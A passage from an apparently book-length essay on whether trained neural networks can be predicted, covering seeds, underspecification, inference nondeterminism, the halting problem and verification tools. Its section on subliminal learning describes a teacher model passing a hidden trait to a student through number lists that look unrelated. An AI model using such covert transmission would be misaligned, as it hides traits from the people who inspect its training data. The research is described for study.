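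This example does not quite show that a small number of configurations is enough. If each of Turing's units was a binary digit, 1,000 of them have 2^1,000 configurations, or about 10^301, which is far fewer than the whole machine's 10^50,000 but far more than Bremermann's computer could examine. Wolfram gives a much smaller example in *A New Kind of Science*, where he reports that very simple programs can produce apparently random behaviour without random input. In one family of such programs, each cell in a row turns black or white according to the previous colours of three cells. The rule has eight entries, so there are only 256 possible rules, and a few produce patterns that look random.

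Turing and Wolfram had the programs and could predict their behavior by running them. Their examples show that a small program can be unpredictable to someone who has seen only its outputs or who wants to know the result without doing the calculation.

A system with only two switches, and therefore four configurations, can produce a result that even someone who has the program cannot predict. Bremermann described a case in which the score is 1/2 when both switches are off, 1 when both are on, and 0 when only one is on. A search that changes one switch at a time, and keeps the change only if the score improves, gets stuck at 1/2 if it starts with both off and stays at 1 if it starts with both on. If a coin toss decides between these two starting points, nobody can tell before the toss where the search will end.

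### How many of the configurations matter?

The number of possible configurations is also larger than the number of different systems. Ashby gave the example of a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, so a signaller can make 64 combinations. An observer at a distance can distinguish only 36 different signals, because he cannot tell the arms apart. One arm up and the other down looks the same to him whichever arm is up.

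Something similar happens inside a neural network. A simple network passes its input to a row of hidden units, each of which does a small calculation, and then adds up their results to produce the output. If an engineer swaps two of these units along with their parameters, the parameter file changes but the output does not, because the order of addition doesn't matter. (Rounding may change the last digit.) With 512 hidden units there are 512! possible orders, or about 10^1166, so a typical configuration is one of about that many that all compute the same function.

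Reordering the hidden units causes an enormous amount of double counting, but removing the duplicates barely changes the exponent. Suppose the network reads a picture of 784 dots and identifies one of ten handwritten digits. With 512 hidden units it has 407,050 parameters, and at 16 bits each it has about 10^1,960,500 configurations. Removing the duplicates due to reordering leaves about 10^1,959,400. There are therefore fewer possible behaviours than configurations, but removing these duplicates does not make the number manageable.

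The number of behaviours is also sometimes small because the task has few possible inputs and outputs. A network with three on/off inputs and one on/off output can receive only eight different inputs, and there are 2^8 = 256 ways to answer them. Even a network with seven billion parameters could have no more than 256 different behaviours on this task. A chatbot, however, has 10^470 possible inputs of 100 items, so there are 2^(10^470) ways just to answer each one yes or no, which is vastly more than the number of configurations. Most conceivable patterns of answers are therefore impossible for any one network design. In Ashby's terms this is a severe constraint, but it helps with prediction only if somebody knows which patterns it excludes.

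Training also cannot reach most of the configurations. Suppose engineers fix the code, the data and everything else except the seed, which is a 64-bit number. Since the rest of the procedure is deterministic, each seed leads to exactly one result. Training can therefore produce at most 2^64 results, or about 1.8 × 10^19, which is also the number of tables for Ashby's box.

A machine may have far fewer possible end states than starting states, because different starting states can lead to the same end state. Ashby observed that when identical deterministic machines start in different states and receive the same inputs, the number of different states among them can fall but never rise. In one of his examples, someone sends a prisoner one of three messages by making a cup of coffee hot, tepid or cold. After a long delay, the coffee will be cold whichever message the sender chose.

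The square-root program in Minsky's chapter works in the same way. For X = 2, it would reach 1.4142 in three rounds from a starting guess of 1 and in nine rounds from a guess of 100. Any positive guess leads to essentially the same answer. A negative guess leads to −1.4142, which also passes the program's test because its square is also 2. If someone picked the starting guess at random, almost nothing about it would affect the answer except its sign, though the sign might matter a great deal to someone who needed the answer as a length.

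### The premises the argument needs

These examples suggest how to repair the argument. The number of configurations can stay in the background, and other premises have to do most of the work:

1. No person chose the network's configuration, because training reached it from a random start.
2. Nobody knows a short description that links the configuration to the network's behaviour.
3. The configurations that training can reach differ in ways that matter.
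4. The network has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all beforehand.
5. So nobody can tell in advance what the network will do on every input that matters.

The first premise is a reply to the claim that the designer must know what the network will do because he designed it. The premise is true of trained networks, but the example of the card full of random digits shows that it is not enough to establish the conclusion. It is not strictly necessary either, since Turing chose every instruction in his small program and could still be surprised by its replies when he ran it.

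The second premise separates a network from an adder or a memory card, which both have short descriptions. The adder's is the rule for one column, and the card's is that it returns what someone has stored. Samuel's checkers program fell in between, because he could see from its weights which features of the board counted most. The premise is about what people know now, and researchers may find short descriptions for parts of a network's behaviour. Whether any short description exists is a separate, mathematical question.

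The third premise would fail if training worked like the square-root program with positive guesses. The random start would then not affect the result, and an engineer who had trained one network would know how the next would behave. In an early experiment, Bremermann and a programmer, S. Salaff, found the opposite when they tried to solve sets of equations by making small random changes and keeping the improvements. They usually got stuck in different places when they started from different values. But their problems were tiny and neural networks use a different method, so only experiments on networks can show how much their results differ from one random start to another.

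This premise matters only before training, because afterwards the engineer has one configuration and what the others would have done is irrelevant. Ashby made a similar point when he wrote that no real machine can be in more than one state at a time. The set of possible states may exist only because a theorist does not know which state the machine is in. For the finished network, the second and fourth premises alone have to support the conclusion.

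The fourth premise shows how size matters to the argument. A network with three on/off inputs may have a configuration that nobody chose or understands, but anyone can test all eight input combinations in a minute and write down the answers. A chatbot has too many possible inputs to test this way. Large numbers prevent people from making up for a lack of understanding by checking everything, but they do not make a system unpredictable.

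### What the repaired argument refutes

The repaired argument refutes the foresight reading if that reading claims that a programmer can predict every case. For trained networks, it shows that fixing a result does not imply knowing it. But it does not rule out predicting how often a network will make a certain kind of mistake, as DeepMind's developers did for AlphaGo's delusions, or predicting what it will do with a particular input that somebody has already tried.

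The argument is weaker against the intention reading. Behaviour that nobody foresaw may still be what the designers wanted, as it was when AlphaGo found good moves. The argument shows only that designers cannot be sure in advance that the network will always do what they want. Refuting the intention reading still requires an actual case of unwanted behaviour, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

The argument is even weaker evidence that machines can originate anything. If nobody chose a machine's configuration, a critic can't say that a person put it there. But nobody chooses the configuration of an untrained network either, and its output is usually worthless. The evidence for origination is what particular systems have produced, including the disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

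Whether machines obey might seem to depend on how many configurations they have, because of what Ashby called the law of requisite variety. As Fischer explains it, a controller needs at least as many states as the thing it controls to be effective. Ranulph Glanville, who wrote on cybernetics, applied the law to a class of thirty pupils. If each pupil's brain has a billion states, the class has 10^270, and Glanville concluded that no teacher could control it in the strict sense.

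Fischer rejects this use of large numbers, although he agrees with Glanville on ethical grounds that teachers should not seek such control. He argues that a controller does not have to go through every combination of states. His example is the screen on which he typed his article. It has about five million pixels, each with 30 bits of colour, so it can show about 2^155,520,000 different pictures, yet a portable computer sets every pixel sixty times a second. (Fischer prints a smaller number of pictures, apparently because he swapped the base and the exponent.)

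A controller can also treat many states as one, which makes its control somewhat less precise. A developer who only wants to be able to stop a network can divide all its states into running and stopped, and then he needs only two responses. This gives him no control over what the network writes while it is running. Whether he can stop it in time depends on how quickly he notices a problem and whether the off switch works, and he cannot infer either from the number of configurations.

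The argument does not weaken the determination reading at all. Each of the network's configurations gives a definite output for a given state and input, however many other configurations exist. Turing held that anyone with the full table for the Manchester computer could predict what it would do, despite its 10^50,000 states. He thought this was more feasible than predicting the universe as a whole, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A digital computer's states are distinct enough that small physical errors do not normally grow in this way.

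The random start does not change this. Turing noted that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine contains a random element, because a machine that takes its choices from the digits of π will look much the same. If engineers keep the seed, the code and the data, and make the processors work in the same order, they can train exactly the same network again, but they may still be unable to predict how it will answer a question it has never been asked.

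## What does starting from random parameters change?

A network cannot learn properly if every parameter starts at the same value, such as 0.5, so engineers use a seed to generate random starting values.

### Why networks start from random numbers

Suppose a small network has to learn the size of a number regardless of its sign, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. It has one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight w and passes on the result, or passes on zero if the result is negative. The network then multiplies what each unit passes on by a second weight v and adds the two:

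output = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

If all four weights start at 0.5, then for x = 1 each unit passes on 0.5, and the output is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The right answer is 1, so the error is 0.5. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to how strongly that weight affects the output. With a step size of 0.1, every weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The two units started with equal weights and received equal corrections, so they remain equal after this step and every later one, and the network can never do more than a network with one unit.

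This network learns to get positive numbers right. But for a negative number, both units output zero, and a slight change to any weight wouldn't change the network's output. Training on negative numbers therefore doesn't change the weights, and the output for −3 stays at zero.

If w₂ starts at −0.5 instead, the first unit responds to positive numbers and the second to negative ones. Training then corrects each unit separately, and the network learns the whole task. Suppose a coin toss decides the sign of each w:

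| Starting w₁ | Starting w₂ | What the trained network gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Zero and positive numbers |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | All numbers |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | All numbers |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | Zero and negative numbers |

Half of these starts fail, and the two that succeed lead to the same network with its units in a different order. Changing the seed can therefore determine whether the network succeeds, or it can make no important difference. With ten units, all ten would get the same sign in only one start out of 512, so a larger network would rarely fail this way.

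The units have to differ, but the differences don't have to be random. An engineer who set the two weights to 0.5 and −0.5 by hand would get a working network every time. In a network with billions of parameters, nobody knows which differences would help, and random numbers are an easy way to make all the units different.

The size of the random numbers also matters. If each of 50 layers multiplied a signal by 1.5, the signal would grow by a factor of more than 600 million, and if each layer halved it, almost nothing would be left. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that people who train large models often see the starting values mainly as a way to avoid such problems, and less as an influence on what the trained network does.

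### From a seed to a trained network

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models repeatedly to find out how much the seed matters. They added nine runs to an existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs.

Each run's seed determined its starting parameters and the order of its training text. Training then took 143,000 steps. In each step, the model predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout about two million tokens of text, and training adjusted the parameters to improve the predictions. The model processed about 300 billion tokens in total. It answered multiple-choice questions at random until around step 1,000, when it started to do better than chance.

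When the starting parameters are random, nobody has chosen them, but a different seed would not necessarily have led to a different trained network. The square-root program, for example, reaches the same answer from any positive starting guess.

Fixing the seed removes the differences between runs but does not make the result predictable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on a counting task, using hundreds of seeds. With seed 93, performance jumped at a certain size, while with seed 205 it improved steadily. Anyone who repeats the experiment with seed 93 should get the same jump, but nobody could have guessed it from the number 93. An engineer could not find out by first training a small network with that seed either, because the starting parameters a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those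 it produces at another.

The unpredictability therefore doesn't come from randomness. If engineers replaced the random number generator with a fixed list of unequal numbers, every run would be the same, but they would know just as little about the result before the first run.

Researchers can also easily be wrong about which random choices an experiment has varied. The main PolyPythias runs change both the starting parameters and the order of the text. The collection also includes models that were supposed to differ only in their starting parameters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that these models had not used different seeds for those parameters, so they had to train replacements.

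### Runs that match on one test and differ on another

The best-known evidence that such random choices matter comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) made 100 copies of one trained BERT model and trained each further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

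McCoy and his co-authors then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The models scored from 0 to 66 percent on these pairs. A model can do well on the standard test by assuming that the second sentence follows if it reuses the words of the first, but this shortcut always gives the wrong answer when the subject and object swap places. The training examples did not clearly favour either the shortcut or the grammar, so small random differences could decide how much each model relied on the shortcut.

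*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 models. The models that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lie in separate regions of the configuration space. The routes between them pass through configurations that score worse, so more training of the same kind would probably not turn one sort of model into the other.

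In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind used in training. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because 1 and 9 satisfy it as well as 4 and 6 do.

Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary photographs, the average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of them, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The two scores had no clear relation, so a developer could not have found the best classifiers for pixelated images by picking those that scored highest on ordinary ones.

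The same authors tested ten models that detect eye disease in retinal images. The models performed similarly on images from familiar camera types, but their performance varied more on a type missing from the training data. The evidence from a skin-disease classifier is weaker. The classifier's accuracy on some skin types varied with the random seed, but for most of those types, chance differences in a small sample could explain the variation.

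Some failures on unfamiliar data don't depend on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues mention a classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. Because the marks predicted cancer in the training pictures, any good learner would probably have used them. A developer can find a fault like that by examining one model and expect it in the next, but she may miss a fault due to underspecification, because it may be absent from the model she examines and present in the next.

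These experiments used models that are now old and small, but newer work has found similar variation. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the networks split into those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. A developer who trains one network at each size may therefore see an ability appear suddenly when only its probability has changed.

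They found the same split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero. At 10 percent, some stayed near zero and others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20 percent, all the models did about as well as guessing or better. The models near zero had mostly failed to answer in the right format, so the difference between seeds was often superficial.

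In 2026 researchers were still finding that seeds could change their conclusions. Some train a model briefly on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets, before they train it on ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that the benefit varied unexpectedly widely between three runs of the same set-up, in models of 154 million parameters and in larger ones. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the effect of such a stage on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9 across three seeds, so with only one seed the researchers could have concluded either that it helped or that it did harm.

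### Evidence that runs converge

Average scores, however, are usually stable. In the 50 PolyPythias runs, models of the same size reached similar accuracy with different seeds, except in two runs at 410 million parameters where training had temporarily gone wrong. In the artificial-language experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining*, three runs without the extra stage averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a range of tasks.

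Such differences are often small enough for developers to ignore. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages for training, using models of 400 million parameters and five seeds for each method. The mean scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run with the better method scored higher than every run with the other. For larger models, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations across three seeds of about half a point at 1.34 billion parameters and less than a tenth of a point at 3.33 billion. Three runs are too few to measure a spread well, but these figures give no sign that the seed matters more in larger models.

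Some of the variation that researchers find comes from the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 further trainings of the smaller BERT model on another language task. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the author's method attributes only 0.21 points to real differences in quality, or about 7 percent of the variance. The rest came from which examples happened to be in the test, so most of the apparently better seeds would lose their advantage on a new test of the same kind.

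Separately trained models also resemble one another internally. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal numbers. The information was about equally easy to recover regardless of the seed, and it emerged at about the same stages of training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares the layers within each model to see which ones process text similarly. The resulting patterns had a correlation above 0.99 across three seeds. However, these runs may have shared some of their starting parameters, because the models took most of their layers from an earlier stage of training, and that would make the agreement less impressive.

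One possible reason for convergence is that random configurations tend to produce simple behaviour. For example, a unit with two on/off inputs might add up the weights of the inputs that are on, add a constant, and turn on if the total is positive. If each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, and the constant can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 configurations. There are 16 possible rules for responding to two inputs. Twelve configurations keep the unit always on and another twelve keep it always off. The remaining twelve each produce a different rule, and no configuration produces the last two rules, one of which is "on if exactly one input is on". A random configuration is therefore twelve times as likely to produce "always on" as "on if both inputs are on".

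Das and colleagues cite research showing a similar preference for simple functions in real networks, both before and after training. They point out that the initial preference helps predict a trained network only if it survives training. To test how much of the starting point survives, they trained image classifiers from random weights of different sizes, with ten seeds for each size.

With one slow and basic training method, every network learned its training pictures almost perfectly, but average accuracy on new pictures fell from 85 percent with the smallest starting weights to 59 percent with the largest. Training for far longer hardly changed this. With Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, the difference shrank from about 26 points to about 4. With a well-tuned standard recipe it disappeared, and accuracy was 94 percent. Training can therefore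 erase a feature of the starting point as thoroughly as the square-root program does. However, the experiment varied the size of the starting weights rather than the seed, so it does not show that different seeds give the same answers.

Two networks with different parameters may also differ only in the order of their units, like the two successful networks in the two-unit example. But reordering units never changes a network's outputs, so it cannot explain why the 100 BERT models' outputs differed.

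### Where the evidence conflicts

Most of these results are compatible because they measure different things. Two models can have the same average score and still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models from different seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models' scores were nearly equal, but kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If two models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62 percent of questions.

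The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained show the same thing. Two classifiers that are each wrong about 24 percent of the time could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 48 percent of pictures. On average, pairs disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary photographs. They disagreed on 51 percent of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, though their accuracy there varied by only about 0.2 percentage points.

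Models with similar internal information can also behave differently. All 100 BERT models started from the same trained network, so they began with the same information about who did what to whom. Further training led some to use that information and others to rely on shared words.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models depend less on the seed. Zhao and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently learned to answer multiple-choice questions from a mixture that split the smaller model's runs into two groups. The small spread at 3.33 billion parameters also suggests that larger models depend less on the seed. But the two failed PolyPythias runs were at the largest size, and in the experiment with 1,000 trainings, the larger BERT model had a real standard deviation of 2.08 points, about ten times that of the smaller one.

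If Zhao and colleagues are right that runs divide when a model is barely able to learn an ability, both patterns make sense. A larger model would reliably learn the abilities on which smaller models' runs divided, but its own runs would divide on other abilities. Nobody has tested this on the largest commercial models, because training one dozens of times would cost too much. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with seven billion parameters each, but its makers have not released them.

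The repaired argument from the number of configurations assumes that the configurations training can reach differ in ways that matter. There is good evidence that they do in their individual answers, their responses to unfamiliar inputs, and abilities that a model has only just become able to learn. For the most part, their average scores on familiar material do not differ enough to matter, and a developer can usually predict those scores from an earlier run.

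### What a shared start lets one model pass to another

The starting parameters can also affect what one model learns from another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat much more often than it did before the training.

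*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a simpler version in which the teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. Teacher and student start with identical parameters, and both have extra outputs that play no part in recognising digits. Nobody trains the teacher's extra outputs, but they change because they depend on the same earlier layers as the digit outputs. The student then trains only to copy the extra outputs, using images of random noise, and gets better at recognising digits without training on any images of them.

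Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the shared starting parameters. When two networks start out identical, each parameter has the same role in both, so making the student's extra outputs more like the teacher's tends to make the shared layers more alike too. If the student starts from different random parameters, the corresponding parameters have different roles, and copying the extra outputs need not pass on anything else.

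By 2026 researchers disagreed about whether the shared start was necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Qwen teacher passed on its skill at counting letters to a student built from the same model, but not to one built from Nemotron, a different model. The Nemotron student scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for a comparison student whose teacher had no special training.

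Tang and colleagues found exceptions. They trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student. Among Pythia models with 160 million parameters, 97 percent of students passed this test when they came from the same model as their teacher, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. With the same starting parameters but a different order of training text, 47 percent passed, with a median gain of 6 points. When both differed, 19 percent still passed, but the median gain was less than 1 point.

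Sharing starting parameters is therefore not necessary, though it made a large difference in these models. It mattered less in a second family, OLMo, with about a billion parameters. Students that shared only the starting parameters with their teacher had a median gain of 2.1 points, and students that shared only the training text gained 3.4. Tang and colleagues warn that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

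The effect can also be fragile. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers when the hidden opening instructions were the same as in training, and in 13 percent when the researchers removed them. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the parameters.

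Subliminal learning illustrates why reading the training data may not be enough to foresee what a model will learn. A careful reader of the number lists would have no reason to expect the student to become fond of cats. Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal was simple. They made artificial lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number came first, and in the Pythia models these lists produced between 40 and 92 percent of the effect. Someone who counted the numbers could have noticed the unusual frequencies, but would still have had to train a student to find out what effect they had.

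### Why identical prompts can give different answers

A chatbot often gives two different answers when asked the same question twice. Usually this is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. This randomness is separate from the random numbers that set the starting parameters, since the trained model is the same both times. Developers can switch off the random choice of tokens by setting a number called the temperature to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

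In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

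The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, but if it subtracts first and then adds, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab found that the calculations a language model normally uses to answer give exactly the same result when a server repeats them on the same group of requests. The order therefore doesn't vary here for the reason many engineers believed, which was that parallel processors finish at unpredictable times.

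A busy server processes users' prompts together in groups of varying size, and the size of the group affects the order in which the server adds numbers for each prompt. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost equally probable, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

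Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the size of the group no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the system slower. In a separate speed test, the better of two new versions took 42 seconds, compared with 26 before the change. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

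To a user, 80 different answers to one prompt seem to refute the determination reading. A defender can reply, as usual, that the input was incomplete, in this case because it left out the other users' requests. Evidence supports the reply here, since the engineers identified the cause and the differences disappeared when they removed its influence.

The repair made the answers identical, so anyone who had seen one knew the other 999. But someone still had to run the model to learn the exact wording of the first.

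## Can a system's behaviour be known without running it?

Running a program does not always reveal what it will do. Suppose a programmer in 1960 had written a program to search for an exception to Euler's conjecture about fifth powers and stop when it found one. After a week without a result, he would not have known whether the program would stop the next day or run forever.

### The halting problem

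That programmer would have benefited from a program that tells in advance whether any other program will stop. Computer scientists call the task of writing such a program the halting problem, and it has no solution. In 1936, Turing proved a closely related result about machines that print digits forever.

The proof starts from the assumption that the program, here called Checker, exists. Given the text of any program and an input, Checker outputs either "stops" or "runs forever" after a finite time, and is always correct. A programmer could then use Checker to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program P and runs Checker to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.

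Suppose Contrary receives its own text. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. Checker is wrong either way, so Checker cannot exist.

Turing also proved that no program can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints a 0. The new program prints a 0 only if P stops, so anyone who could always predict the 0 could solve the halting problem. In 1953 H. G. Rice generalised the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can measure.

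These theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, but they do not show that any program people actually use is beyond analysis. For example, we can prove that Minsky's square-root program stops for every positive X without running it. Every guess after the first is at least as large as the true root, and each further round cuts the excess by at least half, so the error must eventually fall below 0.001. On a real computer, rounding could still keep the program going for a very large X. Engineers can also use a checker that sometimes outputs "don't know", or write only programs whose loops have a fixed limit.

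Neural networks have such a limit, because one pass through a finite network takes a fixed number of multiplications, additions and comparisons, and so always ends. A language model makes one pass for each token, and the software caps the number of tokens. Anyone who has the model can find out what it will do with a particular prompt by running it. The halting problem applies again in principle if an agent can write other programs and run them for an unlimited time, but a time limit removes it.

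### Proving something about every input

Developers often want to know that a system will never do a certain thing, whatever the input, and running it on a few inputs cannot establish that. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, a 2026 paper on checking language models, considers a tester who can only enter text and read the results. In the worst case, the tester has to try every possible input, because any input left out may be the exception. The number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, so a chatbot has far too many to try. To do better, the tester has to look inside the system or find some structure in the set of inputs.

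A very small network shows how looking inside can help. The network that learned the size of a number used units that replace a negative number with zero, which engineers call ReLU units (short for "rectified linear"). Suppose training has left the network with this formula:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Can the output exceed 5 when x is between −3 and 3? There are infinitely many values of x in that range, but each unit is either on (passing on a positive number) or off, so there are only four cases:

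| First unit | Second unit | Values of x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Above 0, up to 3 | x, so at most 3 |
| Off | On | From −3 to just below 0 | −x, so at most 3 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | On | None | None |

Four short calculations prove that the output never exceeds 5 for any x in the range. Within each case, a network of this kind only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so a standard method called linear programming can quickly check whether any input breaks a given limit.

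With n units there are up to 2^n cases. Ten units have at most 1,024 cases, which are easy to go through one by one, but 300 units can have 2^300, the number of configurations of 300 switches, which is far too many.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that a method that is always much faster probably does not exist. They proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that meets a given set of conditions is NP-complete. A single run of the network is enough to check a proposed input, but finding one is at least as hard as a well-known puzzle about setting on/off switches so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition offers three options, such as "A is on, or B is on, or C is on".

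The proof turns each puzzle into a network. If 1 stands for on and 0 for off, a ReLU unit can test the condition in the example:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C))

The output y is 0 if all three switches are off and exactly 1 if any are on. For an option such as "B is off", the network uses 1 − B in place of B. It then adds the results for all the conditions. A puzzle with 50 conditions has a solution only if some input makes the total 50. A method that could check this quickly for every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though they have no proof.

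NP-completeness is about the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Reluplex delayed splitting the problem into "on" and "off" cases for as long as it could. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the units, the rest had only one possible setting.

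For 42 of the networks, Reluplex found that when another aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions, the network never advises that the way is clear. This took about eight hours and 52,080 splits in total. Reluplex ran out of time on another question, about a single network. On a third, it found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table it was meant to replace, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not have ruled out a mistake between the tested points. Katz and colleagues warned that Reluplex rounded its numbers, so its proofs were not fully guaranteed.

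### What verification tools can handle

Most current tools start with a rougher calculation. In the two-unit network, if x is between −3 and 3, each unit's output is between 0 and 3, so their sum is between 0 and 6. This estimate takes almost no work, but it isn't precise enough to show that the output stays below 5. If the tool splits the range at zero, one unit is always off in each half, and the upper limit falls to 3. The best tools combine such estimates with splitting ranges selectively.

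In July 2026 the organisers of an annual competition compared 13 tools on 3,373 questions about neural networks in its main section. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. We can infer little from this figure about networks in general, because the people who proposed the questions had often removed those that were too easy, and each question had a time limit.

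The smallest network had a few hundred parameters and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million. But most of the questions about images concerned very small changes, such as whether the network would still recognise a picture if every colour value could shift by 1 part in 255. The competition also included two image networks that were transformers, the design behind today's language models. Their makers had cut them down to fewer than 80,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify.

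The winning tool sometimes failed even on networks that developers had specially trained to make such guarantees possible. In a separate experiment with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. For one classifier, it failed to finish 14 percent of the questions.

A verifier is also a program and can have bugs. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that the organisers recorded as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, although its developers had used Claude to write it in two months.

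For language, the tools could handle only small parts of a system. One set of questions was about classifiers that detect whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, or whether a medical question is risky. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies those numbers. The verifier checks only the small network. It can prove that the network gives the right label to every point in a box of numbers, but not that every rewording of the sentence falls inside the box.

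*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes a little further, with GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It gives guaranteed limits on attention in the model's first two layers, for small changes around five sample inputs. Attention is the calculation that determines how much each token affects the others. These limits are far from a proof about what a chatbot will write. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give sound but incomplete results. If a verifier proves a property, the property holds, but the verifier may fail to prove many others that also hold.

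### Is there ever a shortcut?

Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility seems to give a more direct reason why people have to run a system to know what it will do. Some processes have shortcuts. For example, you can work out that a million days after a Monday is a Tuesday without counting the days, because dividing a million by seven leaves a remainder of one. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to find step n is to go through the steps before it.

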